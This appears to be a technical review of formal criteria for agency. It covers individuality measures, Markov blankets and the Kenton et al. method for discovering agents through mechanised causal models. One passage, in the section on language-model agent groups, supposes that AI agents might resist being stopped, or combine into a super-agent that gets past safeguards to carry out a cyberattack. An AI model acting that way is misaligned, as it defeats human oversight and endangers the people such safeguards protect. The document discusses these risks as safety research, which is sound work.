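# Formal criteria for agency at its own causal level, and how agency emerges from interacting parts

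## What separates an agent from a collection of parts

An agent is a bounded system that directs its behaviour at some outcome. Humans are the clearest example, and researchers disagree about bacteria, companies and software. An aggregate is a collection of parts whose joint behaviour gives no reason to treat it as one agent. How to distinguish the two is an old problem with no agreed answer. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) noted that biology has good accounts of replication and metabolism but no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises. Philosophers have mostly started from human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

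Ten people who happen to be walking the same way down a street can look like a marching column from a rooftop. If the street is blocked, some turn left, some wait and one goes home. When snow blocks the path of a ten-person mountain rescue team, its members regroup, divide the slope among themselves and carry on towards the missing climber. If one of them twists an ankle, another picks up the radio. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) draw much the same contrast in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, between a random assortment of individuals and a well-organised team. They add that such a group may have no leader (an improvising jazz ensemble) and that its members may not even share an objective (buyers and sellers in a market).

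Most people can easily tell the walkers from the rescuers, but a formula is still useful because intuition fails in both directions, as the forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* argues. Our ancestors saw intentions all over nature, and we may overlook an agent whose intent is not located in any single body.

### Two questions

Is the rescue team an agent? Does the team level have causal effects of its own, or is "the team" only shorthand for ten people?

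Goal-directed behavior and causation at the level of the whole can occur separately. If a rescue team's leader dictates every step by radio, the team still searches and finds a way round the snow, but the leader's orders already account for all of it, and the team level adds no further cause. The pressure of a gas in a sealed pot does act as a cause at the level of the whole, since it lifts the lid whichever molecules do the pushing, but nobody thinks the gas has a goal.

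Some authors treat these questions together. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, links agency to a distinctive form of causality, so we speak of actions, norms and goals where physics has events, laws and equilibria. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, more strictly require a higher-level cause to have laws of its own that the lower level does not fix. A summary of brain activity such as an EEG trace cannot change unless the neurons' activity changes, so no experimenter can alter the summary alone and see what follows. The requirement is contested, and the philosopher James Woodward, whom they discuss, would rather relax the rule about what counts as a clean intervention.

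Jørgensen and colleagues use a behavioural test for collective agents, which are agents whose parts are themselves agents. A group is a collective agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The test doesn't require settling whether the group is a cause over and above its members, which seems a good reason to keep the two questions separate. Someone could watch a team for a day and learn that it is trying to reach the climber without learning whether the team is such a cause.

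### What an agent needs

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) reviewed earlier definitions and found that most relied on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which needed defining as much as "agent" did. They then set out three conditions for agency, which several of the formal proposals start from or react against.

One proposed condition for agency is individuality, meaning that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary had to be drawn by an observer, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it maintains its own boundary by continually rebuilding its membrane.

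The agent must also be the source of what it does, which is harder to pin down than it sounds. One could ask who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is plainly doing something. One could measure statistical influence, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ physically for only a split second at the top. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker idea, which they call interactional asymmetry and write like this:

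dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical because each side affects the other. The equation for p, a part of Q, breaks this symmetry because the agent changes p over some stretch of time T. A diver, for example, uses leg muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then causes the descent. The agent must make such changes systematically and repeatedly, but not all the time.

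The remaining condition is normativity. The system must itself generate a goal or norm by which its activity can succeed or fail. Planets don't meet this condition, because they cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body and use its energy, but people don't generally call them actions, because they serve no norm of the person's.

Barandiaran and colleagues ran five cases through the conditions:

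| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

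The cell, the tremors and the kitten each fail only one condition, which is the reason for requiring all three. The bacterium has become the standard example of a system that meets them all. *Transforming Agency* (2024) also uses it, and tests large language models against the same conditions.

A thermostat meets these standards poorly. The factory determined its boundary and its owner chooses the temperature, so it sets neither its own identity nor its own norm. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, would still count it as an agent to some degree. They define agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction, and they consider a human more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more of one than a thermostat.

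The disagreement about thermostats stems from a disagreement about method. According to Ohmura and colleagues, Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that the three conditions describe how agency appears and are difficult to express mathematically. He proposed interpreting systems from outside using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and checking whether the resulting predictions are correct. Ohmura and colleagues reply that predicting behaviour is not the same as finding the mechanism that produces it. Both sides have a point. A purely behavioural test can cover thermostats, mice and firms alike, but for the same reason it may explain little about why any of them does what it does.

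*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) uses a leaner working definition, in which an agent is an entity that is part of a strictly larger system and shows perception, action and goal-directedness. Any goal counts, including one that a designer put there. Biehl wanted to know what distinguishes a room with a human in it from an empty room, since the same laws of physics hold in both. To avoid fooling himself, he worked in toy universes, which are finite sets of variables that change step by step according to fixed probabilities.

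Biehl proposes that an entity in such a universe is a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also have this property, so being an entity is not enough to be an agent. Biehl formally defines entity, action and perception, but not goal-directedness, which is arguably the hardest of the four to define. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues later proposed a causal definition of agents in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022).

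### Levels, interventions and bits

The formal tests share a few concepts. The micro level describes a system in terms of its parts, and the macro level describes it more coarsely, as a whole. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many micro states to one macro state.

Biehl describes a set of on-off cells that together work much like a thermostat. With four cells, for example, if at most half are on, each cell that is off switches on with a fixed probability, say one in four. If more than half are on, each cell that is on switches off with the same probability. The cells have 16 micro states, but grouping these by how many cells are on gives only five macro states, from 0 to 4, with six micro states sharing the count of 2. From 4 the count falls by one on average, and from 0 it rises by one on average, so it hovers around the middle, although no cell has "two on" as its target.

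Counting is a good coarse-graining here because the present count is enough to predict the next one, whichever cells are on. Recording only cell number one would be a bad coarse-graining because its next state depends on the other three.

In a structural causal model, a function computes each variable's value from its direct causes and some random noise. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If half of all weeks are dry, Jones waters in every dry week and no others, and either rain or the sprinkler keeps the grass green, then the grass is green every week. A neighbour who only records what happens will see green grass whether or not the sprinkler ran, and may well conclude that the sprinkler does nothing.

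Unlike a diary entry, an intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the variable's function with a fixed value. If the sprinkler is locked off, the grass goes brown in half of the weeks, revealing a dependence that Jones's sensible watering had hidden. This problem is common in the study of agents, because a system that is good at holding something steady removes the correlations that would reveal the system's influence. In a room with a working thermostat, for example, the temperature stays flat while the heater turns on and off for no visible reason.

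Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a variable is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The four cells have 4 bits if all sixteen states are equally likely, and grass that is always green has 0. Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one variable tells us about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

When all sixteen states are equally likely, the number of cells that are on contains about 2.03 of the 4 bits in the full state, so the coarse-graining discards roughly half of the information.

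In the neighbour's diary, sprinkler and grass share 0 bits, since the grass never varies. Suppose somebody sets the sprinkler each week by tossing a coin. The grass is now brown a quarter of the time, which gives it an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing the sprinkler's setting reduces that uncertainty to 0.5 bits on average, so the two share about 0.31 bits. Causal emergence is the claim that a macro description has more causal strength or more predictive information than its parts. Some measures of it also set a variable at random and count the bits it shares with its effect.

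### Five recurring cases

A thermostat, a mouse looking for cheese, an ant colony, a firm and a group of language-model agents are useful test cases because they raise different difficulties. The thermostat has a target, but people set it. The mouse is the easy case because it has a skin that marks its boundary and a goal that an experimenter can test by moving the cheese and seeing whether the mouse changes course. In an ant colony, both the individual ants and the colony are candidates for agency, and the colony has no skin.

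People often talk about firms as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that a sentence like "company C is pursuing a new strategy" can be a helpful approximation for predicting what happens next. Biehl nevertheless lists companies, societies and nation states among the more controversial examples of agents.

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, and people now run them in large groups. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers a study of 936 such agents doing research over 12 weeks. Humans picked the broad themes, while the agents chose the hypotheses and designs and exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created. Each agent typically led a single study from start to finish, which suggests a collection of individuals. But the agents also traded critiques and scripts and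 developed norms, and one laboratory founded its own journal, with an editor. These observations don't settle whether the agents formed a team, which is roughly why people want formal criteria.

The question matters for AI safety because AI agents, unlike other hazards, might resist our attempts to stop them if their goals conflict with ours. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues give the contrasting example of an asteroid, which may hit the Earth but will not resist being deflected. They also ask when a system of agents becomes a "meta-agent", such as an organisation. If that can happen by accident, checking each AI system separately for bad goals would not be enough. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that several simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that no member has, or pool individually harmless capabilities to get past safeguards and carry out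 a cyberattack.

Their worked example is an actor-critic algorithm, which learns from reward using two components. The actor adjusts its choices to raise the score that the critic gives them, and the critic adjusts only to predict the reward accurately. Neither component maximises the reward itself, but the two together behave as though they did.

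## Finding where a system ends and its environment begins

Most tests of agency start from a list of which variables belong to the system and which belong to its surroundings. A mouse's skin marks its boundary, but a group of language-model agents that share chat rooms and scripts has no comparable marker, so it is unclear whether the scripts are part of the group. Because a wrong boundary invalidates any test that follows, several researchers have tried to derive the boundary from how the variables behave.

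In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to an exoplanet who must pick out its living things without knowing what life there looks like. They propose looking for collections of variables that carry information from their own past into their own future, because cell walls and reproduction may not be reliable guides. Most worker ants, for example, never reproduce, yet their colony lasts. Individuality in this sense can be a matter of degree, and one individual can contain others.

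### Predicting a system from its own past

Let S be the present state of the system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. Together S and E predict S′ to some extent, and the rules of mutual information allow two ways of dividing the credit:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The upper line credits the system with everything its own past predicts and leaves the environment the remainder. The lower line credits the environment before the system. Krakauer and colleagues name three of the terms:

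A* = I(S′; S), organismal individuality

A = I(S′; S | E), colonial individuality

nC = I(S′; E | S), environmental determination

Suppose a weathervane can point only north or south, the wind can blow only from the north or the south, and we record both once an hour. A rusted vane is unaffected by the wind and has a 10% chance of reversing each hour. Its next direction carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing its present direction reduces this to 0.47 bits, so A* is 0.53. A free vane always takes the direction the wind had an hour earlier. The wind may be changeable (a new coin toss every hour) or steady (a 90% chance of staying the same each hour). A ratchet vane reverses when the wind is from the north and stays put when it is from the south.

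| Case | A* | A | nC | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusted vane, changeable wind | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Free vane, changeable wind | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Free vane, steady wind | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Ratchet vane, changeable wind | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The rusted vane's position depends on its own previous position, while the free vane's depends on the wind, and the measures clearly distinguish the two in changeable weather. In steady weather, A* gives both the same score, even though the free vane's past predicts its future only because the wind's past predicts the wind's future.

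Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues had already encountered this problem in *Autonomy* (2008). They proposed measuring autonomy as the information shared between a system's successive states given the environment's history, which extends A by conditioning on more of the environment's past. This works when the system cannot influence its environment. When the system controls its environment completely, subtracting the environment's contribution also removes the system's own, so they recommend A* instead. When each influences the other, the recorded states alone cannot determine which is responsible.

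An intervention can settle the question if we know which variables act on which. Suppose someone turns the vane by hand each hour, at random. The rusted vane still keeps 0.53 bits of information about where the hand left it, while the free vane keeps none in any weather. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" autonomy measure along these lines, which sets the system's states as often as they would normally occur (Albantakis, 2021, *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*). The ratchet vane is still a problem because its next position depends jointly on the vane and the wind, and neither alone predicts it.

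Krakauer and colleagues attach biology to these numbers. Organisms, on their account, score high on A* because they carry a good deal of information about their surroundings already, through inheritance or learning. Microbes carry less and regulate themselves through constant exchange with what is around them, which raises A. A vortex in a heated fluid owes its shape to the temperature gradient, so nC dominates. They also simulate a pair of on-off units, coded +1 and −1, in which the system's next state is +1 with probability

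1 / (1 + exp(−2(αs + βe + γse)))

Here s and e are the present states of the system and the environment. A rusted vane has α at about 1.1 and β and γ at zero, while a large γ gives something like the ratchet. As γ grows, the organismal score persists only where α is large, and the colonial score is clearest where α and β are small.

I would not rely much on the biological names, though. When the simulated environment has a memory, a system that mostly follows it gets a high A*, and Krakauer and colleagues take this to mean that the system has adapted. By that reasoning a weathervane would count as adapted, which seems too generous. The names also changed while the algebra stayed the same. In the 2014 preprint of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, the same five researchers expected organisms to score high on A and colonies to score high on A* − A, but in 2020 A became the colonial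 measure.

### Where to stop drawing the line

To find a boundary with these measures, we start with a small system, move one variable at a time from the environment into it, and check whether the score improves. It nearly always does, and A and A* never fall as the system grows, so the procedure would keep adding variables until the system included the whole environment. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that precise boundaries would need an added penalty on size.

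The choice of penalty strongly affects where the boundary falls. If we count the wind as part of the free vane, A* for the pair is 1 bit in both changeable and steady weather. An obvious penalty is to divide by the number of variables, which gives 0.5 bits per variable. In changeable weather this beats the vane alone, which scores 0, so the vane and the wind form one individual. In steady weather the vane alone scores 0.53 and narrowly wins, so the wind belongs to the environment.

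Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues also adjusted for size when they applied A* to a simulated ecosystem in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025). Each species in their model thrives or dies out depending on which others are present. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate and scored groups of different sizes. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species predicted their own future better than single species did, and groups of five or six scored best. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where no stable population survives, single species scored highest. Other measures that take the environment into account showed the same pattern, which is reassuring because results can depend heavily on the size penalty.

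Searching for the best boundary also takes a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. Researchers must also choose the time step, and a very short or very long one will hide the regularities. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) finds that measures based on correlations over time are limited in how well they separate system from environment, and uses integrated information instead, which is how much causal power a system loses when cut in two.

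### Markov blankets

One can also look for the boundary layer itself. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. With μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket,

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

which is the same as I(μ; η | b) = 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for reasoning about networks of variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made it a criterion for living things in *Life as we know it* (2013). He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a cell, these might be its receptors and its means of swimming.

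In his free energy principle, Friston starts from such a boundary and concludes that the inside models the outside. His argument is roughly that a system that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states, so we can assign each state a long-run probability p. To persist, the system must on average drift from improbable states towards probable ones. Each state of the blanket also has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If different blanket states have different most likely internal states, we can pair each of those internal states with the most likely external state for the same blanket state.

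Take a stone on a beach, with its surface as the blanket. Suppose that for every degree the surface is above its average, the core is typically half a degree above its own average and the air two degrees above. A core that is half a degree warm then goes with air that is two degrees warm, and somebody with a thermometer in the core could estimate the weather. Friston treats this estimate as a belief q_μ(η), held by the internal states about the external ones, and defines the free energy

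F = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − log p(b, μ)

D measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution, and is zero when they match. The other term is large when the system is in an improbable state. When D is zero, F equals this other term, so drifting towards more probable states is the same as reducing F. Statisticians reduce F to fit approximate Bayesian beliefs to data, so we can describe the system as if it were inferring what lies outside it. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston extended the argument from living things to things in general.

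Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, objected to the mathematics. They pointed out that papers had defined the blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and they gave counterexamples to the central step of the 2013 argument. The stone, for example, has a blanket in one sense, because its core touches the air only through its surface. But it does not satisfy the equation, which is a stronger condition. The core holds some of yesterday's heat, so after a passing shower has cooled the surface, a warm core still suggests warm weather. The surface's current state therefore does not screen off the core from the air.

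Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that of these observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They pointed out that the critique concerns an early formulation, and they distinguished exact from approximate inference. Making the principle's assumptions more explicit is a fair defence, but it leaves open how many real systems satisfy them.

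Aguilera and colleagues examined that question in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, using linear systems with random noise, which are about the simplest systems the principle could apply to. They found that the blanket condition and the other requirements held only in a narrow range of cases. In those cases the system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things. They also found that the derivation equates the motion of a system's average state with the average of its motions, which is wrong even for linear systems unless the system's past stops affecting its motion.

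In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues accept more of the mathematics but criticize the interpretation. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries in the world. Any model with enough variables will contain Pearl blankets, and where they fall depends on which variables the modeller included. Inferring a physical boundary from a Pearl blanket requires assumptions that the formula does not contain. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the two uses lie on a continuum, so we need not choose between treating blankets as modelling tools and treating them as real boundaries.

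It seems to me the more damaging objection to using the equation as a boundary test is that it only checks a division into inside, blanket and outside that somebody has already proposed. In his 2013 simulation of a primordial soup, Friston took the most densely connected cluster of particles as the inside, then worked out its blanket. That is a sensible choice, but it identifies the inside by density of connection rather than by the blanket.

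Raja and colleagues argued in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021) that some interesting systems have no blanket, so the principle cannot cover them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) argues in response that as systems gain variables, the probability of finding a blanket between their parts approaches 1, provided we accept "soft" blankets that leak a little. That may preserve the principle's generality, but if almost any division of a large system has a soft blanket, finding one tells us very little about where the system ends.

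Friston's definition requires more than the equation. The small artificial agents that Albantakis studies have sensors and motors that together form a blanket in Pearl's causal sense, but she does not count them as blankets in Friston's sense because the agents do not organise themselves. A system can still easily be said to perform inference, since even a simple feedback device fits the mathematics of Bayesian inference with a model that the observer supplies, as Horibe and Suzuki (2025) observe in *Agency at the Interface*.

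### Patterns that move and change their material

Each method so far has sorted a fixed list of variables into inside and outside. This does not work for things that move. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a glider is a small group of live cells that travels diagonally, so it consists of different cells over time. Its path depends on what it runs into, so no single list of cells can identify the glider in every run.

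Biehl raises a related difficulty about identity. Many methods find structures at one moment, find structures again at the next, and then have to match them up. If two gliders collide and one comes out, which one was it? He thinks that Friston's 2013 blanket has this problem as well. His solution is to look for whole patterns in space and time, where a pattern specifies the values of particular variables at particular moments. To test a pattern x, he divides it into parts and compares its probability with what it would be if the parts were independent:

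log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_k)) ]

He repeats this for every way of dividing the pattern and keeps the smallest result. If that is above zero, the pattern is an entity.

Biehl's simplest universe has two independent variables that never change, like two lamps that are each set on or off by a separate coin toss and stay that way for three moments. The pattern "lamp 1 is on at all three moments" has probability 1/2. If we split off one moment, the probabilities of the two parts multiply to 1/4. The whole is twice as probable as that product, so the result is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Splitting the pattern into three separate moments gives 2 bits. The smallest result is 1 bit, which is above 0, so the lamp's history is an entity. A pattern that covers both lamps has probability 1/4, and splitting it between the lamps also gives 1/4. The result is then 0, so the pair is only an aggregate.

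A weakness of the score is that it alone does not favour the full history over its overlapping fragments. "Lamp 1 is on at the first two moments" also scores 1 bit, as does "Lamp 1 is on at the last two moments". The calculation also grows quickly, since a pattern of only ten values has 115,974 divisions to check. Biehl worked out examples with two on-off variables and says large systems would need substantial approximations.

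A probability test may also count exact copies as one entity, because when a parent produces two identical offspring, the presence of each makes the other more probable. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) starts from this problem, again in grids of cells. Although the copies have identical contents, an experimenter can test whether they are separate by disturbing one and seeing whether the disturbance reaches the other. Two regions are separate when the later state of one carries almost no information about the disturbance to the other.

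To follow an individual through time, Doubrovinski measures the length of the program needed to compute its new contents from the old ones, and the old from the new. A lineage is a chain of regions in which no step needs more than k bits of program. After enough steps, every part may have changed, as in the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. The k-bit limit is not sufficient, because if the original object can be described in a few bits, a chain within the limit can lead off through empty space. Only the disturbance test excludes such a chain. For one rule, in which a cell's state is set by whether an even or odd number of its neighbours are on, Doubrovinski proves that a square region of side q becomes four separate individuals by step q.

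### Boundaries without goals

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, it would still identify many things that are not agents. A rusted weathervane carries its past into its future as well as anything in the table. A stone has a surface and, with some idealisation, a core that tracks the weather. Krakauer and colleagues even give vortices their own category. They say that telling living individuals from other physical ones also requires some mechanism that monitors internal states and corrects deviations, but none of A*, A or nC tests for one.

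In a 2018 proposal summarised in *Hybrid Life* (2022), Kolchinsky and Wolpert try to identify which information matters to a system. They scramble the information the system shares with its environment and see how it fares afterwards. A mouse goes hungry if its knowledge of the cheese's location no longer matches the kitchen, but a stone is not harmed if its core temperature no longer matches the air. This separates useful information from mere correlation, although a system can depend on its surroundings without acting on them.

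A candle flame has a visible edge and keeps its shape while all its gas is replaced, but it depends completely on its surroundings. Unlike a bacterium, which can swim somewhere else when it runs short of sugar, a flame that runs short of wax burns down where it is and goes out.

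## Testing whether a system adapts to the effects of its actions

A bacterium's swimming away from a spot without sugar is evidence of agency only if it swims because of where swimming takes it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition an experimenter can check by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action from the information it has. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

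Their contrasting case is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing would reduce the flow more, so someone who looked only at the outcome might think the rock had a purpose. An earlier test by Orseau and colleagues could lead to the same mistake because it is based only on what a system actually does. If someone fits a wider pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water runs past it.

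### Putting the rules into the model

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and sets off left or right across an icy floor. It ends up on the side it was heading for with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left.

An ordinary causal model of this has three variables in a chain, D → X → U, and treats the rules that connect them as fixed. A mechanised causal model adds a mechanism variable for each one, which sets how that variable depends on its direct causes.

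| Ordinary variable | What it records | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| D | direction in which the mouse sets off | the mouse's policy |
| X | side on which the mouse ends up | p, how reliable the ice is |
| U | whether the mouse gets the cheese | q, where the cheese tends to be |

Each mechanism variable has an arrow to its own ordinary variable, and may also have arrows to other mechanism variables. An arrow from q to the policy means that changing where the cheese tends to be changes how the mouse behaves. This arrow points against the order of events, because in any single run the mouse chooses before it finds the cheese.

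Such arrows are unusual because people who build causal models commonly assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents break this assumption, which is how Kenton and colleagues identify them.

Suppose the mouse runs the course many times and learns only from earlier runs. To intervene on the mechanism q, an experimenter must move the cheese in every run, so that the mouse can learn about the change. If she secretly moves it in only one late run, the mouse cannot respond, and she has intervened on U alone. She measures the policy by watching many runs after the learning has levelled off. With several agents, one mouse may know about the new arrangement while another doesn't. Earlier work assumed that either every agent sees an intervention before choosing a policy or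 none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to mixed cases.

Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to derive the backwards arrow from ordinary forwards causation. Such an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and collects a reward. In the first round, the payout rates affect the reward, and the reward affects the policy for the second round. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the diagram, it shows a direct arrow from the payout rates to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds into one diagram gives the backwards arrow, which runs from the reward mechanism (the payout rates) to the policy.

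In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) generalises this step. He first models a learning process update by update, then derives a second model of the stable behaviour it may settle into. He likens the update-by-update model to a physical description and the model of stable behaviour to Dennett's intentional stance. The settled system can be described as pursuing a goal even though no single update involves one.

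### Detecting the arrows

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm builds the mechanised model from experimental results. To test whether a variable W directly affects a variable V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, including the mechanisms, and switches W between two settings. If the distribution of V changes for at least one choice of settings, she draws an arrow from W to V. The mouse example has six variables, so she has 30 ordered pairs to check.

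Take the pairs that end at the policy. Heading right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and heading left gets it with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The advantage of heading right is the difference between them:

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

| p | q | Cheese if it heads right | Cheese if it heads left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
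| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Moving the cheese mostly to the left reverses the best policy, so there is an arrow from q to the policy. On slipperier ice, at p = 0.60, the mouse eats less but still does best by heading right. Heading left becomes the best policy only when p drops below one half, so that the mouse usually lands on the side it was avoiding. An experimenter who tried only p = 0.60 would wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't depend on the ice. She would also miss the response if she changed p and q together, as in the last row.

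The mouse now adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. The algorithm separates the two by labelling some arrows between mechanisms as "terminal", which takes two more interventions.

The experimenter cuts W off from whatever it affects, then checks whether V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism. For the ice, W is the mouse's position. If she tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about slipping. It stops adapting to p, so the arrow from p to the policy is not terminal. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse continues to adapt to q.

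She then cuts V off from whatever V affects. If she places the mouse on a random side regardless of where it was heading, its direction has no consequences, so the mouse should stop adapting to q. It does stop, so the arrow from q to the policy is terminal. This check excludes responses that don't depend on consequences. Suppose the motor of the cheese dispenser warms the floor, so that moving the cheese also changes how slippery the ice is. The floor would still warm if the mouse's position didn't affect its chance of cheese, so the arrow to the ice's slipperiness is not terminal. The change in the ice therefore gives no reason to conclude that the ice is pursuing the cheese.

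The second algorithm uses the labels to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility, which is something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is neither. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent. If X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, there are no terminal arrows and the algorithm finds no agent.

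Researchers can also use the arrows to correct a safety analysis. Recommendation systems may nudge people towards extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt had helped develop a proposed remedy that would reward the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by shifting those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, their clicks would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the system's policy. The policy would therefore adapt to how recommendations sway people, a dependence missing from the original diagram.

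### What the experimenter has to supply

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms return the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every intervention and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. If somebody places the mouse at random, for example, all its policies are equally good, so changing direction would invalidate the test. The experimenter must also be able to give any variable any deterministic rule, and no mechanism except an agent's policy may have a terminal arrow pointing to it. With weaker assumptions, the algorithms can still detect decisions if the agent cares enough about the outcome and has a chance to respond, but they may also detect decisions where there are none.

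The proof also requires that each agent's decisions lead to its own utility and that different agents have separate utilities. Kenton and colleagues show that when a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the second algorithm merges them into one agent. The algorithm can also fail to detect an agent whose decisions don't lead to its own utility. For example, a bakery might choose between good and bad butter at the same cost, with customers who must buy before they taste. The butter affects the customers' enjoyment, and their purchases affect the bakery's profit, but no chain of ordinary variables leads from the butter to the profit. The butter affects profit only through the bakery's reputation, which changes the customers' policy, so the algorithm classifies the choice of butter as a chance variable.

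Running the experiments can take a lot of work. In the comments on his forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zac Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he had not considered it in detail. The square is roughly the number of pairs of variables, but the published procedure also goes through the settings of all the other variables for each pair. With twenty on-off variables, ruling out a single arrow could mean testing 2¹⁸, or 262,144, settings of the other eighteen. For a neural network, each new setting of a mechanism may also require another training run. Everitt replied in the longer discussion of *Discovering Agents* that the experiment is valuable mainly because it is possible in principle, which makes the concept of an agent more precise. That is reasonable for a definition, but it leaves the practical problem of finding agents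 largely unsolved.

The answer also depends on which variables someone chooses to include in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that a workshop builds from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the model contains all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits only the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. Each answer makes some sense, since a designer chose the blueprint to get a good thermometer and wanted a good thermometer to get correct readings. Kenton expects that a model with coarser variables will still show that some agent is present, although the number of agents can change, as it does for the actor-critic algorithm. He says he has no results on this yet.

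*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we must agree which changes of behaviour count as adapting before we can decide whether a system is adaptive.

### Thermostats and frozen networks

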